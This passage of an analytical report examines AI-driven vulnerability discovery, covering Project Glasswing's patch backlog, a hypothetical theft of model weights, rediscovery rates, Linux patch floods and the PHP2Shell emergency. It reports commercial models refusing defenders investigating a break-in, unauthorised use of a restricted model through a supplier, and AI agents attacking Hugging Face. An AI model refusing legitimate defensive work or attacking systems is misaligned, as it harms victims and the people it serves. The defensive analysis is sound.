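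A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with cyber safeguards. The partners therefore had this kind of model to themselves for nine weeks after the announcement, plus the earlier weeks of private use. Their head start over attackers may have continued after the release, because the safeguards on Fable 5 block most hacking work, but it would end at once if a thief stole the weights.

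### Fixes in the partners' own products

The partners found far more flaws with the model than they could have without it. Anthropic said that after about a month they had together found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two severity grades on the usual scale. Cloudflare, which had been among the first to patch Heartbleed, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

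Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox web browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison leaves out how much computing and staff time Mozilla used for each version, so the better model may not account for the whole increase.

Firefox is well suited to a patching surge. Mozilla has paid programmers who know the code, it decides when to publish a new version, and most copies of the browser update themselves. Users therefore received all 271 fixes by installing one release. Other partners also put more fixes into each release, and one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual.

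By October the totals were much larger. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws. Outsiders can't check most of these. Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026) that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch the flaws they find in their own software, and that these flaws don't appear in Anthropic's public record. That record covers only open-source projects, where patching went much more slowly.

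### The open-source figures of May 22

Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its first results, published on May 22, show how much work remains after a model finds a flaw.

| Number | What it counts | Who judged the severity |
|---|---|---|
| 23,019 | Suspected flaws of every severity | Mythos Preview |
| 6,202 | Suspected flaws rated high or critical | Mythos Preview |
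| 1,752 | Those of the 6,202 that people had checked | Mythos Preview |
| 1,587 | Those of the 1,752 that were real | Mythos Preview |
| 1,094 | Those of the 1,752 confirmed as high or critical | Human reviewers |
| 530 | High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | Reviewers, maintainers or the model |
| 75 | Those of the 530 that maintainers had patched | Reviewers, maintainers or the model |

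Six independent security firms did most of the checking. Of the 1,752 suspected flaws they and Anthropic examined, 90.6% were real, but the model had overstated the severity of 493 of these 1,587 real flaws. That left 62.4% of the checked findings both real and serious. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate assumes that the unchecked findings are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones, so it is too high if the reviewers began with the most convincing cases.

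The 4,450 serious-looking findings missing from the table's third row were still waiting for a reviewer, and nobody had rejected them. The 530 reported flaws include 175 that no reviewer had confirmed and that are therefore not among the 1,094 confirmed ones, so the rows do not narrow in a single sequence from 23,019 flaws to 75 repairs. Some maintainers had asked to receive findings without waiting for a check, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these, including the 175, which the model had rated high or critical.

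Anthropic also had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Adding them to the 530 and leaving out the 175 unchecked reports gives 1,182. That is more than the 1,094 in the fifth row, so some of these flaws must have come from outside that group. They may include flaws that the model had at first rated as less serious.

As the last two rows show, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many maintainers were still early in the 90 days its disclosure policy allowed. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, in which case Anthropic had to find the fix by searching the code with Claude. Maintainers also already had too much work, and the new reports added to it.

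Several maintainers told Anthropic they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design fixes. The two-week average patch time that Anthropic reported can only include flaws already patched. The 455 unpatched flaws might take much longer, so defenders planning a surge can't count on a typical open-source fix within two weeks.

Maintainers seem to have dealt with the serious flaws first. Coopersmith (2026) copied the totals for all severities on the same day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. Of the 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, 97 had patches. Among the 1,066 less serious flaws, 22 had patches, or 2%. Most reports of these lesser flaws had gone out without a human check, so some may not have described real flaws.

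### From May to November

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings. The newest version, from November 2, counts findings of all severities, including those by other Claude models, so it should be compared with the totals that Coopersmith copied, not with the 530 and 75.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
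| Reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, so Anthropic was partly right that more patches would follow with time. But over these five months, total reported flaws rose by 3,491 and total patches by 532, or between six and seven new reports for every new patch. Reported flaws without a known fix nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

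Maintainers received more reports than these totals suggest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many findings that duplicated others of its own, and some that it had withdrawn. But not every remaining report needs a patch, because a maintainer may decide that a flaw is harmless in the way people use the program.

Human review was also slow. By November the security firms had checked 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner. Projects that join receive the model's findings as soon as a scan ends, without human review.

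Early results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest how much work this leaves for maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's maintainers had decided 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess nine. Some of the rejected reports may describe ordinary bugs worth fixing. The share confirmed so far is still far below the 94% that the security firms judged real, but that figure includes flaws someone else had already reported and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

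Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws, so the most overloaded projects would get little from it. In a surge, developers could save weeks by skipping the human check, but they would also need to give the overloaded projects people to read the reports.

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, considers the whole programme a failure. It points out that only 217 of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, are marked as fixed. The dashboard's count of patches is almost three times as high, at 629. Most of the 37,966 are suspected flaws that nobody has reported to a maintainer, so no maintainer could have fixed them. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's article with the dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism is right and some rests on a misreading.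 VulnCheck's central complaint holds on either count, since even 629 patches cover only one in eight reported flaws.

VulnCheck also traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of the flaws. It takes this as a sign that the findings are of little use to attackers. An equally plausible explanation is that private reporting let maintainers fix many flaws before attackers knew about them. Attackers may also have had easier ways to break into systems.

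In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic expected readers to trust it without details. The ledger partly addresses these complaints. For each finding it lists a *hash*, a short code calculated from the full description. Anyone who later receives the description can repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic wrote it before the hash was listed and has not changed it since. Until the description is shared, the hash doesn't help attackers, but readers also can't use it to judge how serious the flaw is.

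Anthropic has since shortened its deadlines. From January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for any other. Its main reason, given in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), is that other people searching with AI are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so it no longer stays secret for months. Anthropic will allow more time where a fix is hard to install, as in critical infrastructure, and will still agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

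Shorter deadlines will press maintainers to act, but those with a long backlog may miss them, and Anthropic would then publish flaws that have no fix. Some maintainers had already missed the old deadline, and in November Anthropic gave them another 30 days. It keeps a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A theft of the model would fall between these cases, because defenders would know that the thief could find a flaw but not whether he had. They would need to agree on a deadline for that situation with the large projects beforehand.

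On October 8, six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Around 200 organisations were taking part by then, and no thief was known to be competing with them.

### Unauthorised use through a supplier

Anthropic failed to keep Mythos Preview within the chosen group. The data-labelling contractors who obtained a key in April 2026 could use the model for roughly two weeks before the company learned of the breach. Anthropic could then shut them out quickly because they had only a key, not the weights. They got in through a supplier rather than a selected partner, so choosing partners carefully would not have stopped them.

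If a developer issued keys to 1,000 organisations in a one-week surge, their employees and suppliers would all become possible routes to the model. The thief would gain little from one of these keys because he has his own copy, but other criminals would gain a great deal. The developer could limit the damage by issuing keys that expire after a few days and work only from a known network, and by watching for unusual use.

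The defenders' findings need at least as much protection as the model. A list of several thousand serious flaws without fixes would save attackers the trouble of searching, whatever model they used. Each organisation in a surge should therefore see only the flaws in software it can repair.

### Commercial models that refused to help defenders

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to reconstruct what the intruder had done, but the models refused. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are freely available, on their own computers.

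The refusals occur because a safeguard that checks only the request has little to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. An investigator has to show the model pieces of a real attack and ask how they work, and an attacker who wanted to copy the method might ask the same questions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its generally available models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". These safeguards make the models harder to misuse, but they also block victims who need urgent help and have not applied for an exemption.

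A thief would not face such refusals, so defenders with ordinary accounts would be at a disadvantage even though they use the same model. In a surge, they would need a version that does not refuse them. The developer could provide one quickly by loosening the separate screening programs, as Anthropic does for users of Mythos 5. Deciding who may use this version takes longer, so the developer would have to do most of that work before a theft.

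Hugging Face's solution, a model on the victim's own computers, also keeps working if the internet connection is cut, and evidence that may contain passwords or customer data never leaves the building. But few organisations have the hardware to run a large model, and a freely available one may be weaker than the model the thief stole.

### Who should have access

By autumn 2026 defenders could get help from the leading companies' models in several ways.

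| Programme | Who can take part | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations chosen for the reach of their software | Direct use of Mythos models |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals who apply and pass Anthropic's checks | Models with fewer safeguards, in three tiers |
| Claude Security | Anthropic's enterprise customers | Flaws and suggested fixes found by Mythos 5 |
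| OSS Scanner | Important open-source projects that sign up | Regular scans, without human review |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Security teams vetted by OpenAI | OpenAI's models for cybersecurity work |

Anthropic at first chose Glasswing's members by the importance of their code, whereas OpenAI's programme grants access to security teams that pass its checks. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. In October, Anthropic opened its expanded verification programme to applications and placed Glasswing's members in its Specialized Access tier.

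The case for limiting access to a small group is that a few hundred software makers can protect millions of organisations by repairing their own products. Most hospitals, for example, don't write the programs they depend on, so a hospital gains more when Microsoft repairs Windows than when its own staff receive a model that finds flaws in Windows. Each additional user also adds some risk of misuse, and the contractors' two weeks with Mythos Preview show that this risk is not just theoretical.

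Critics reply that the chosen companies already have the best security staff. Hospitals, water utilities and small firms often run custom software that no large company will check. They may also need help finding old equipment on their networks or investigating a break-in. The June expansion added some healthcare and utility organisations, but Anthropic looked for members whose failure could harm very large numbers of people, so a local clinic would not qualify. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

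Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it. Foreign governments have similar concerns. Europe obtained Mythos only after "a standoff", according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the best long-term home for such projects. Such a body could also set the rules for a surge, when the developer would otherwise be deciding in a hurry and under suspicion for having lost its model.

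One compromise is to give defenders the model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's scanning service for businesses, Claude Security, has been able to run on Mythos 5 since August. Customers can't ask the model to write an attack, and a person must approve each fix. In a surge, a developer could offer such scans to many more organisations than it could vet for direct use. It would still have to check that they own the code they submit, so that criminals couldn't have someone else's program scanned. Scans also wouldn't help a victim in Hugging Face's position, whose staff needed to ask questions about an attack that had already happened.

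Many small organisations need people more than they need access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security work, but, as TNW observed, "credits are not maintainers". The credits help only projects that already have someone to use them. Anthropic's October programme for power, water and transport systems is more promising because it provides engineers who work on site, as well as the models and information about threats.

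After a theft, vetting remains worthwhile while only the thief has a copy, because restricting access still keeps the model from other criminals. A developer could vet hospitals, utilities and important maintainers in advance and leave their accounts inactive until an emergency. If the thief published the weights, any criminal with suitable hardware could run the model, and keeping it from a small hospital would protect almost nobody. The developer should then accept much lighter checks on defenders, but it would still have reason to refuse anonymous customers, since many criminals could not afford the hardware to run their own copy.

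## Would defenders and thief find the same flaws?

A surge removes only the flaws that the defenders find. Suppose the thief finds 150 serious flaws and the defenders, searching the same programs, find 200. If 60 flaws are on both lists, the overlap is 40% of the thief's list. Even if every machine receives all 200 repairs, the thief can still exploit the other 90 flaws on his list. The 140 repairs for flaws he hasn't found may stop him later, but until everyone installs them, other attackers can study them to learn where the flaws are.

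Partial overlap protects better against attacks that need several flaws in sequence, like the one Mythos Preview built against Linux. Such an attack fails if defenders have fixed any one of its flaws and the thief has no other flaw to replace it. With an overlap of 40%, the chance that defenders have fixed at least one of three flaws is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

### Why one model produces different lists

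A language model writes its output piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random from several likely ones. Two runs with identical instructions can therefore start in different places, such as one with the code that opens images and the other with the code that checks passwords. What each run finds there then affects what it examines next.

More computing power offsets some of this randomness by allowing more runs. If a single run has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, 50 independent runs have a 92% chance of finding it. That falls to 40% for a flaw with a 1% chance per run, and to 5% for one with a 0.1% chance. If a large program contained 5,000 flaws that each had a 0.1% chance of being found per run, a thief would find about five of them in a single run, and defenders with 50 runs would probably miss nearly all of those five.

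Instructions and tools also affect where the model looks for flaws. Anthropic offers approved customers the set-up that it and its partners used with Mythos Preview. One part maps a program's code and starts more copies of the model to search it, and another identifies likely points of attack so that the model looks there first. A thief who has only the weights must build his own set-up, which may lead the model to other parts of the program. He may also want to search different programs. If he wants to break into one ministry's network, he might search a brand of firewall that the defenders left for later, and the two searches would then have no flaws in common for that product, however much computing power the defenders have.

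Access to the source code of commercial products should help the defenders find more flaws than the thief, but a search of that code can miss flaws that arise only when a company assembles and configures the product. With open-source software, both sides can read the same code.

The thief can also train the stolen copy further, for example on flaws it has already found. The developer's copy then becomes a poorer guide to what the stolen one can do. Further training takes skill and computing power, so it matters more some months after a theft than in the first week.

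Defenders can allow for some of these differences by running part of the search as a thief might, with simple tools, without source code, and on the products a spy would choose.

### How often people find the same flaw

Long before AI models could find flaws in bulk, researchers measured how often human searchers found the same ones. Ablon and Bogart examined a private collection of zero-days in RAND's 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The collection held about 200 entries and belonged to a company that sold them to governments and other customers, according to Benton's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*. The study's main measure was the collision rate, which Ablon defined as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose within a given time.

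The rates were low. CyberScoop reported 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years, the longest period the data allowed. The average flaw in the collection lasted 6.9 years before it became public or a change to the program happened to remove it. Brown of Exodus, another seller, told Motherboard for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience flaws lasted closer to one year on average and three at most.

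Later that year, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, reported much higher rates. They used software makers' records of reported flaws and counted how many flaws of high or critical severity had a second report from a different person or organisation. For OpenSSL, they also included medium-severity flaws.

| Software | Years | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
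| Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. In the first version, the researchers trusted the "duplicate" label in Chrome's records, but some of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, and others were repeat reports from the same person. When the researchers checked the duplicates by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

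The two OpenSSL duplicates don't include Heartbleed, which Neel Mehta of Google and the company Codenomicon found independently, because OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta. The count for OpenSSL is therefore too low. However, Heartbleed is famous partly because of this coincidence, while the many flaws that only one person found get little attention.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. A company that sells zero-days wants flaws that will last, so its collection probably contains few that are easy to find. The records of Chrome and Android contain every serious flaw that anyone reported, including the easy ones. Google also pays outsiders for reports, which attracts many people to the same programs.

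Another difference is that RAND counted a flaw only when it became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted private reports to the maker. Their count stops once the fix is public, because nobody then has a reason to report the flaw again. For Chrome, the largest group of second reports came within a week of the first, and only 10 of 195 came more than six months later. A second person might have found more of the flaws if the maker had taken longer to fix them.

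Neither method can count finders who keep quiet, as a thief would. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this problem with the RAND study, since critics of secret stockpiles mostly worry about other countries' spies finding the same flaws. The NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published offer a little evidence. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already used one of five serious flaws in the leak in attacks, and the software's maker had patched it. That is 20%, but five flaws are far too few for a reliable rate, and nobody outside the NSA knows how typical they were of its collection.

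The thief's list would probably resemble the RAND collection more than the flaws reported to Chrome, because he would keep the ones that give him working attacks on well-defended targets. At RAND's rediscovery rate of less than 1% in 90 days, a three-month surge would remove almost nothing he had. But that rate comes from scattered researchers who followed their own interests and methods, while defenders in a surge would deliberately search the most important programs, many times over, with the same model the thief has.

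Defenders and thief should also find more of the same flaws because they would be using the same model. Herr and colleagues found that many second discoveries of a flaw came from people using similar or identical tools. The model can, however, search in far more varied ways than the testing programs of 2017.

### What AI searches show so far

Nobody seems to have published data on how much the findings of two searches with the same AI model overlap, or on how many AI reports to Linux or curl describe the same flaw. The available evidence is indirect.

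Anthropic dropped duplicates from its dashboard, which shows that its searches do find some flaws more than once. The company says it shortened its disclosure deadlines because outsiders with AI increasingly find the same flaws. That claim deserves some weight because Anthropic has seen tens of thousands of findings, but it did not publish how often this happens.

A newer model can find many flaws that an earlier one missed. Mozilla searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, and two browser versions later Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws. Some of these may have been in new code, but the earlier search probably missed most of them. Defenders who had only the developer's previous model after a theft would therefore be likely to miss many flaws that the thief could find. A thief who improved his copy might gain a similar advantage over defenders who used the original.

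A developer could measure the overlap directly and cheaply before any theft. Separate teams would run the model on the same version of a large program, each with its own tools, and the developer would compare the flaws they found. The result would show whether a surge could remove most of the flaws a thief would find or only a small part of them.

### Estimating what nobody has found

During a surge, the defenders can't see the thief's list of flaws, but they can compare two searches of their own. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones.

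Suppose team A finds 200 flaws in a program, team B finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. Team A found 60 of team B's 150, or 40%. If team A was equally good at finding the rest, its 200 flaws are 40% of the total, so the total is 200 / 0.4, or 500. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the number shared:

200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the teams found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different flaws, so by this estimate 210 remain unfound.

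The estimate is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. In the following invented program, the teams get the same counts, but the true total is 1,000.

| | In the program | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Hard flaws | 900 | 120 | 90 | 12 |
| All flaws | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

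The teams see only the last three numbers in the bottom row. They conclude that 210 flaws remain, when the real number is 710. Team B found 30% of the flaws on team A's list but only 15% of all the flaws in the program, because team A's list contained a large share of easy ones.

Real flaws do seem to differ this much. About 20% of the Chrome flaws with a second finder also had a third. If every flaw had been equally easy to find and the reports had arrived by chance, the figure would have been about 6%. Part of the gap may exist because some flaws took longer to fix, which left more time for people to report them. But Herr and colleagues also suspected that many of the repeatedly reported flaws, one of which had 11 duplicate reports, were easier to find.

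Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the teams divide the program between them, they will find few of the same flaws however thorough they are. The overlap will also look too small if they describe the same flaw differently and nobody notices that the reports match.

Two teams using the same model will both miss the flaws it cannot find, so their estimate leaves those flaws out. This matters less than usual in a surge, because the thief's copy cannot find them either until he trains it further.

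Defenders can learn more from repeated searches by recording how many runs found each flaw. If a flaw turned up in 30 of 50 runs, the thief has very likely found it too, while a flaw that turned up once may be known to nobody else. Among equally serious flaws, defenders should repair the frequently found ones first.

### Whether flaws run out

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding flaws did any good. Finding and fixing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have discovered it, and publishing the fix reveals the flaw while many machines are still unpatched. Rescorla examined records of past flaws and found no clear sign that the rate of discovery was falling. If so many flaws remain that fixing some doesn't noticeably slow the discovery of others, an attacker is unlikely to find the same ones as defenders, and finding and fixing them may do more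 harm than good.

Andy Ozment replied with evidence that different people do find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues report that in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, he found more than one discoverer credited for just under 8% of flaws. He and Stuart Schechter then studied seven and a half years of the operating system OpenBSD, up to 2005. They separated the flaws present at the start from those that programmers added later, because flaws in new code could hide a decline in reports of the old ones. Reports of the old flaws did become rarer, which contradicts the idea that the supply is endless, but the decline was slow. The median lifetime of the old flaws was at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

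The findings on both sides of the debate apply only partly to a surge. Rescorla's attackers searched separately from the defenders, whereas a model thief uses the same tool as the defenders and is therefore more likely to find a given flaw. The slow decline in reported OpenBSD flaws reflects what human researchers could find at the time, and more capable searchers could still find many more. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that had been in the code for most of the study without anyone reporting it.

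### The tide in Linux

Linux provides the most closely watched test of whether AI searches are using up the supply of flaws. Its core, the kernel, has more than 41 million lines of code. For each new version, developers add their changes during a short period called the merge window. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, then publishes a series of test versions, which normally contain fewer changes as the final release approaches.

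Linux kernel updates stayed large in 2026. In August, TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported that Torvalds called their size part of a "new normal" and attributed it to reviews by AI tools. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reported that maintainers felt "completely overwhelmed" by the number of CVE entries. Many of these entries describe bugs that would be hard to use in an attack, because the kernel team assigns CVE numbers very freely.

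Torvalds (2026) gave a more hopeful report in *Linux 7.4-rc2* on November 8. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF (a part of the kernel that lets users run small programs inside it), had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds wrote that this "sounds lovely if true", that most other areas had probably not reached that point, and that the situation might be starting to improve. He added, "Don't hold your breath". In a headline listed by Hendrix and Faler (2026) in *Bugmageddon?*, The Register described this as signs that the patch flood "has peaked", though Torvalds did not use that word.

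There was little evidence of a peak in the next few weeks. *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4* (González, 2026) reported that Torvalds called the November 22 test version enormous, with small fixes everywhere. The next one, a week later, was still larger than usual for that stage, according to *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC5 Released* (sk, 2026). Many of its fixes were for code that runs only when something rare goes wrong, a kind of code that language models are good at checking. Across all software, the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025.

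The size of a test version is a poor measure of how many flaws remain, though. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a count of 19,671 changes in the merge window, but Rudra's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (2026) suggests that developers may also have hurried their work into version 7.4 because people expected it to receive long-term support. Automated edits added much of the bulk in the November 8 version. The kernel has a label for changes made with AI help, but when Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for a large release in September, nobody had used the label to check, according to Constantin's *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (2026).

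Even a real fall in the flood of reports and patches could have several explanations. In BPF, fixes may have overtaken reports because people were fixing faster. Starovoitov alone had 40 changes in the November 8 version, about a dozen of them tests. Reports can also become rarer because searchers have moved on to other programs, or because current models have found most of the flaws they can and no better one has arrived. Patches can become rarer because nobody is available to review them. One reviewer gave up his work on the kernel's memory management because poor AI-written patches wasted so much of his time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

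To test whether undiscovered flaws are becoming scarcer, researchers would have to run the same model on the same code in repeated rounds, with the same amount of searching in each, and count the new serious flaws found each time. If the tenth round found almost none, a thief with the same model would probably find little more in that code. The result would apply only to the version searched, since developers changed the kernel almost 20,000 times for a single version.

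## Autumn 2026: emergency patching of PHP and Java, and its side effects

While Linux developers waited to see whether the flood of reports would ease, organisations around the world had to install urgent fixes for PHP in October 2026 and for Java in November. Calif, a small security firm, had used AI to find critical flaws in both. The people who run servers faced much the same work as they would in a surge, although nobody had stolen a model.

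PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages when visitors request them. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use it, including those built with the publishing systems WordPress and Drupal.

### How the PHP flaws came to light

*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) describes the delay in fixing the problem. In 2024 a developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing something else. The security team suspected that an attack might be possible but could not find one. It drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to crash, or requiring code changes in many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, now calls the delay "a structural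 failure".

Calif began an audit of PHP on July 30, 2026, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On August 11 it reported that an attacker could use the old problem to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. On August 24, Wiz, a cloud security firm owned by Google, reported another way to exploit it.

This is a rare documented case of separate searchers using AI to find the same flaw at almost the same time. Calif was working within OpenAI's programme, so the two may well have used the same models. One case is not enough to estimate how often searchers find the same flaws, and this flaw was in code that handles nearly every request, where any searcher would look early. The foundation had also arranged for PHP to be scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. It credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the danger, so the Mythos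 scan probably either missed the flaw or failed to show how serious it was.

The reports led to two CVE entries for flaws that the press called PHP2Shell. Both flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without a password, and both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). The difficulty of an attack depended on how the server ran PHP. The first flaw worked with default settings in one common setup, but in another the attacker also needed suitable code in the website. The finder demonstrated that the second flaw could be used to take over one real application.

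The foundation's security staff treated the repair as their top priority from August 11, eventually working through weekends and around the clock. It still took 71 days, mainly because it was hard to decide which side effects millions of websites could tolerate. Between July 1 and mid-October, the same staff also published 15 CVE entries and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

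### The embargo breaks

The foundation planned to release the fix on October 22 and gave it to software distributors in advance so they could prepare their own updates. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17 (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026; InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026), three days before the news began to spread online. Whoever made the attempt had therefore either found a flaw independently or heard about it from someone who knew. The attempt could also have been a researcher's test.

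On the afternoon of October 20, the two CVE numbers began circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported that a forum user had revealed the news without knowing it was secret. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread and, according to the foundation, helped others develop attacks faster. The foundation examined several attack programs that appeared that evening and found none that worked.

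Early the next morning Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, released versions containing the fix. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) describes the foundation's complaint that any attacker could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Chainguard did not answer Greig's questions for *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). The foundation brought its own release forward by a day, to October 21, but could not release the fix sooner because it was still packaging it.

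A fairly small group had kept the secret for ten weeks, and it leaked in the final few days, when many more people probably knew. In a surge, the coordinator should finish and package a fix before telling distributors, then give them hours instead of days. Some distributors would miss the shorter deadline, as some Linux teams did with Heartbleed, but a thief would have less time to exploit a leak.

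### October 21 and the following week

The American security agencies told organisations to update PHP immediately or take their systems offline, according to *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Companies and governments took down hundreds of websites that day. InfoQ reported that many operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether they had installed it.

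Makers of other products faced the same question, as they had with Log4j. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat among the companies that published advisories. Bulk hacking attempts began shortly after the release, and Cloudflare had reported millions by October 22, according to *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

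Another PHP flaw became public on October 23, before a fix was available. Three days later, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported that a PHP flaw, apparently this one, would get no emergency patch. It was still unpatched on the morning of November 19, when Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, wrote that updates were coming.

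Later that day PHP released fixes for seven critical flaws. One fix corrected an incomplete repair from October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Even an organisation that had installed the October update within an hour was therefore still partly exposed for 29 days, probably without knowing it, and had to update again. The PHP team had spent ten weeks on the October repair, so more time alone does not guarantee a complete one.

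### How many servers could take the fix

Greig reports that the security service VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) used versions so old that the PHP project no longer fixes them. Only 85,000 (less than 2%) had the newest release available before the emergency. Most of the others on supported versions could update, but their owners had already fallen behind on routine releases. Cisco's security research group, Talos, estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched.

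These figures describe PHP's users just before the fix was released, not how quickly they installed it. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* tracks installation hour by hour, with separate counts for each country, network and PHP version. It counts a server as patched if an earlier scan found an affected version and a later one finds a fixed version. The tracker is a much better tool than anyone had in the first two days of Heartbleed, and a surge coordinator could use it to find networks that are slow to patch.

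Version numbers can be misleading, though. Some Linux distributors add a security fix to an old version of a program without changing its number, so a scanner may count a repaired server as vulnerable. Other servers hide their version. Old versions are a harder problem, because PHP publishes no official fix for version 8.1 or earlier. Website owners who use them have to either move to a newer version, which may require rewriting parts of the site, or pay someone else to adapt the fix.

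### Java4Shell

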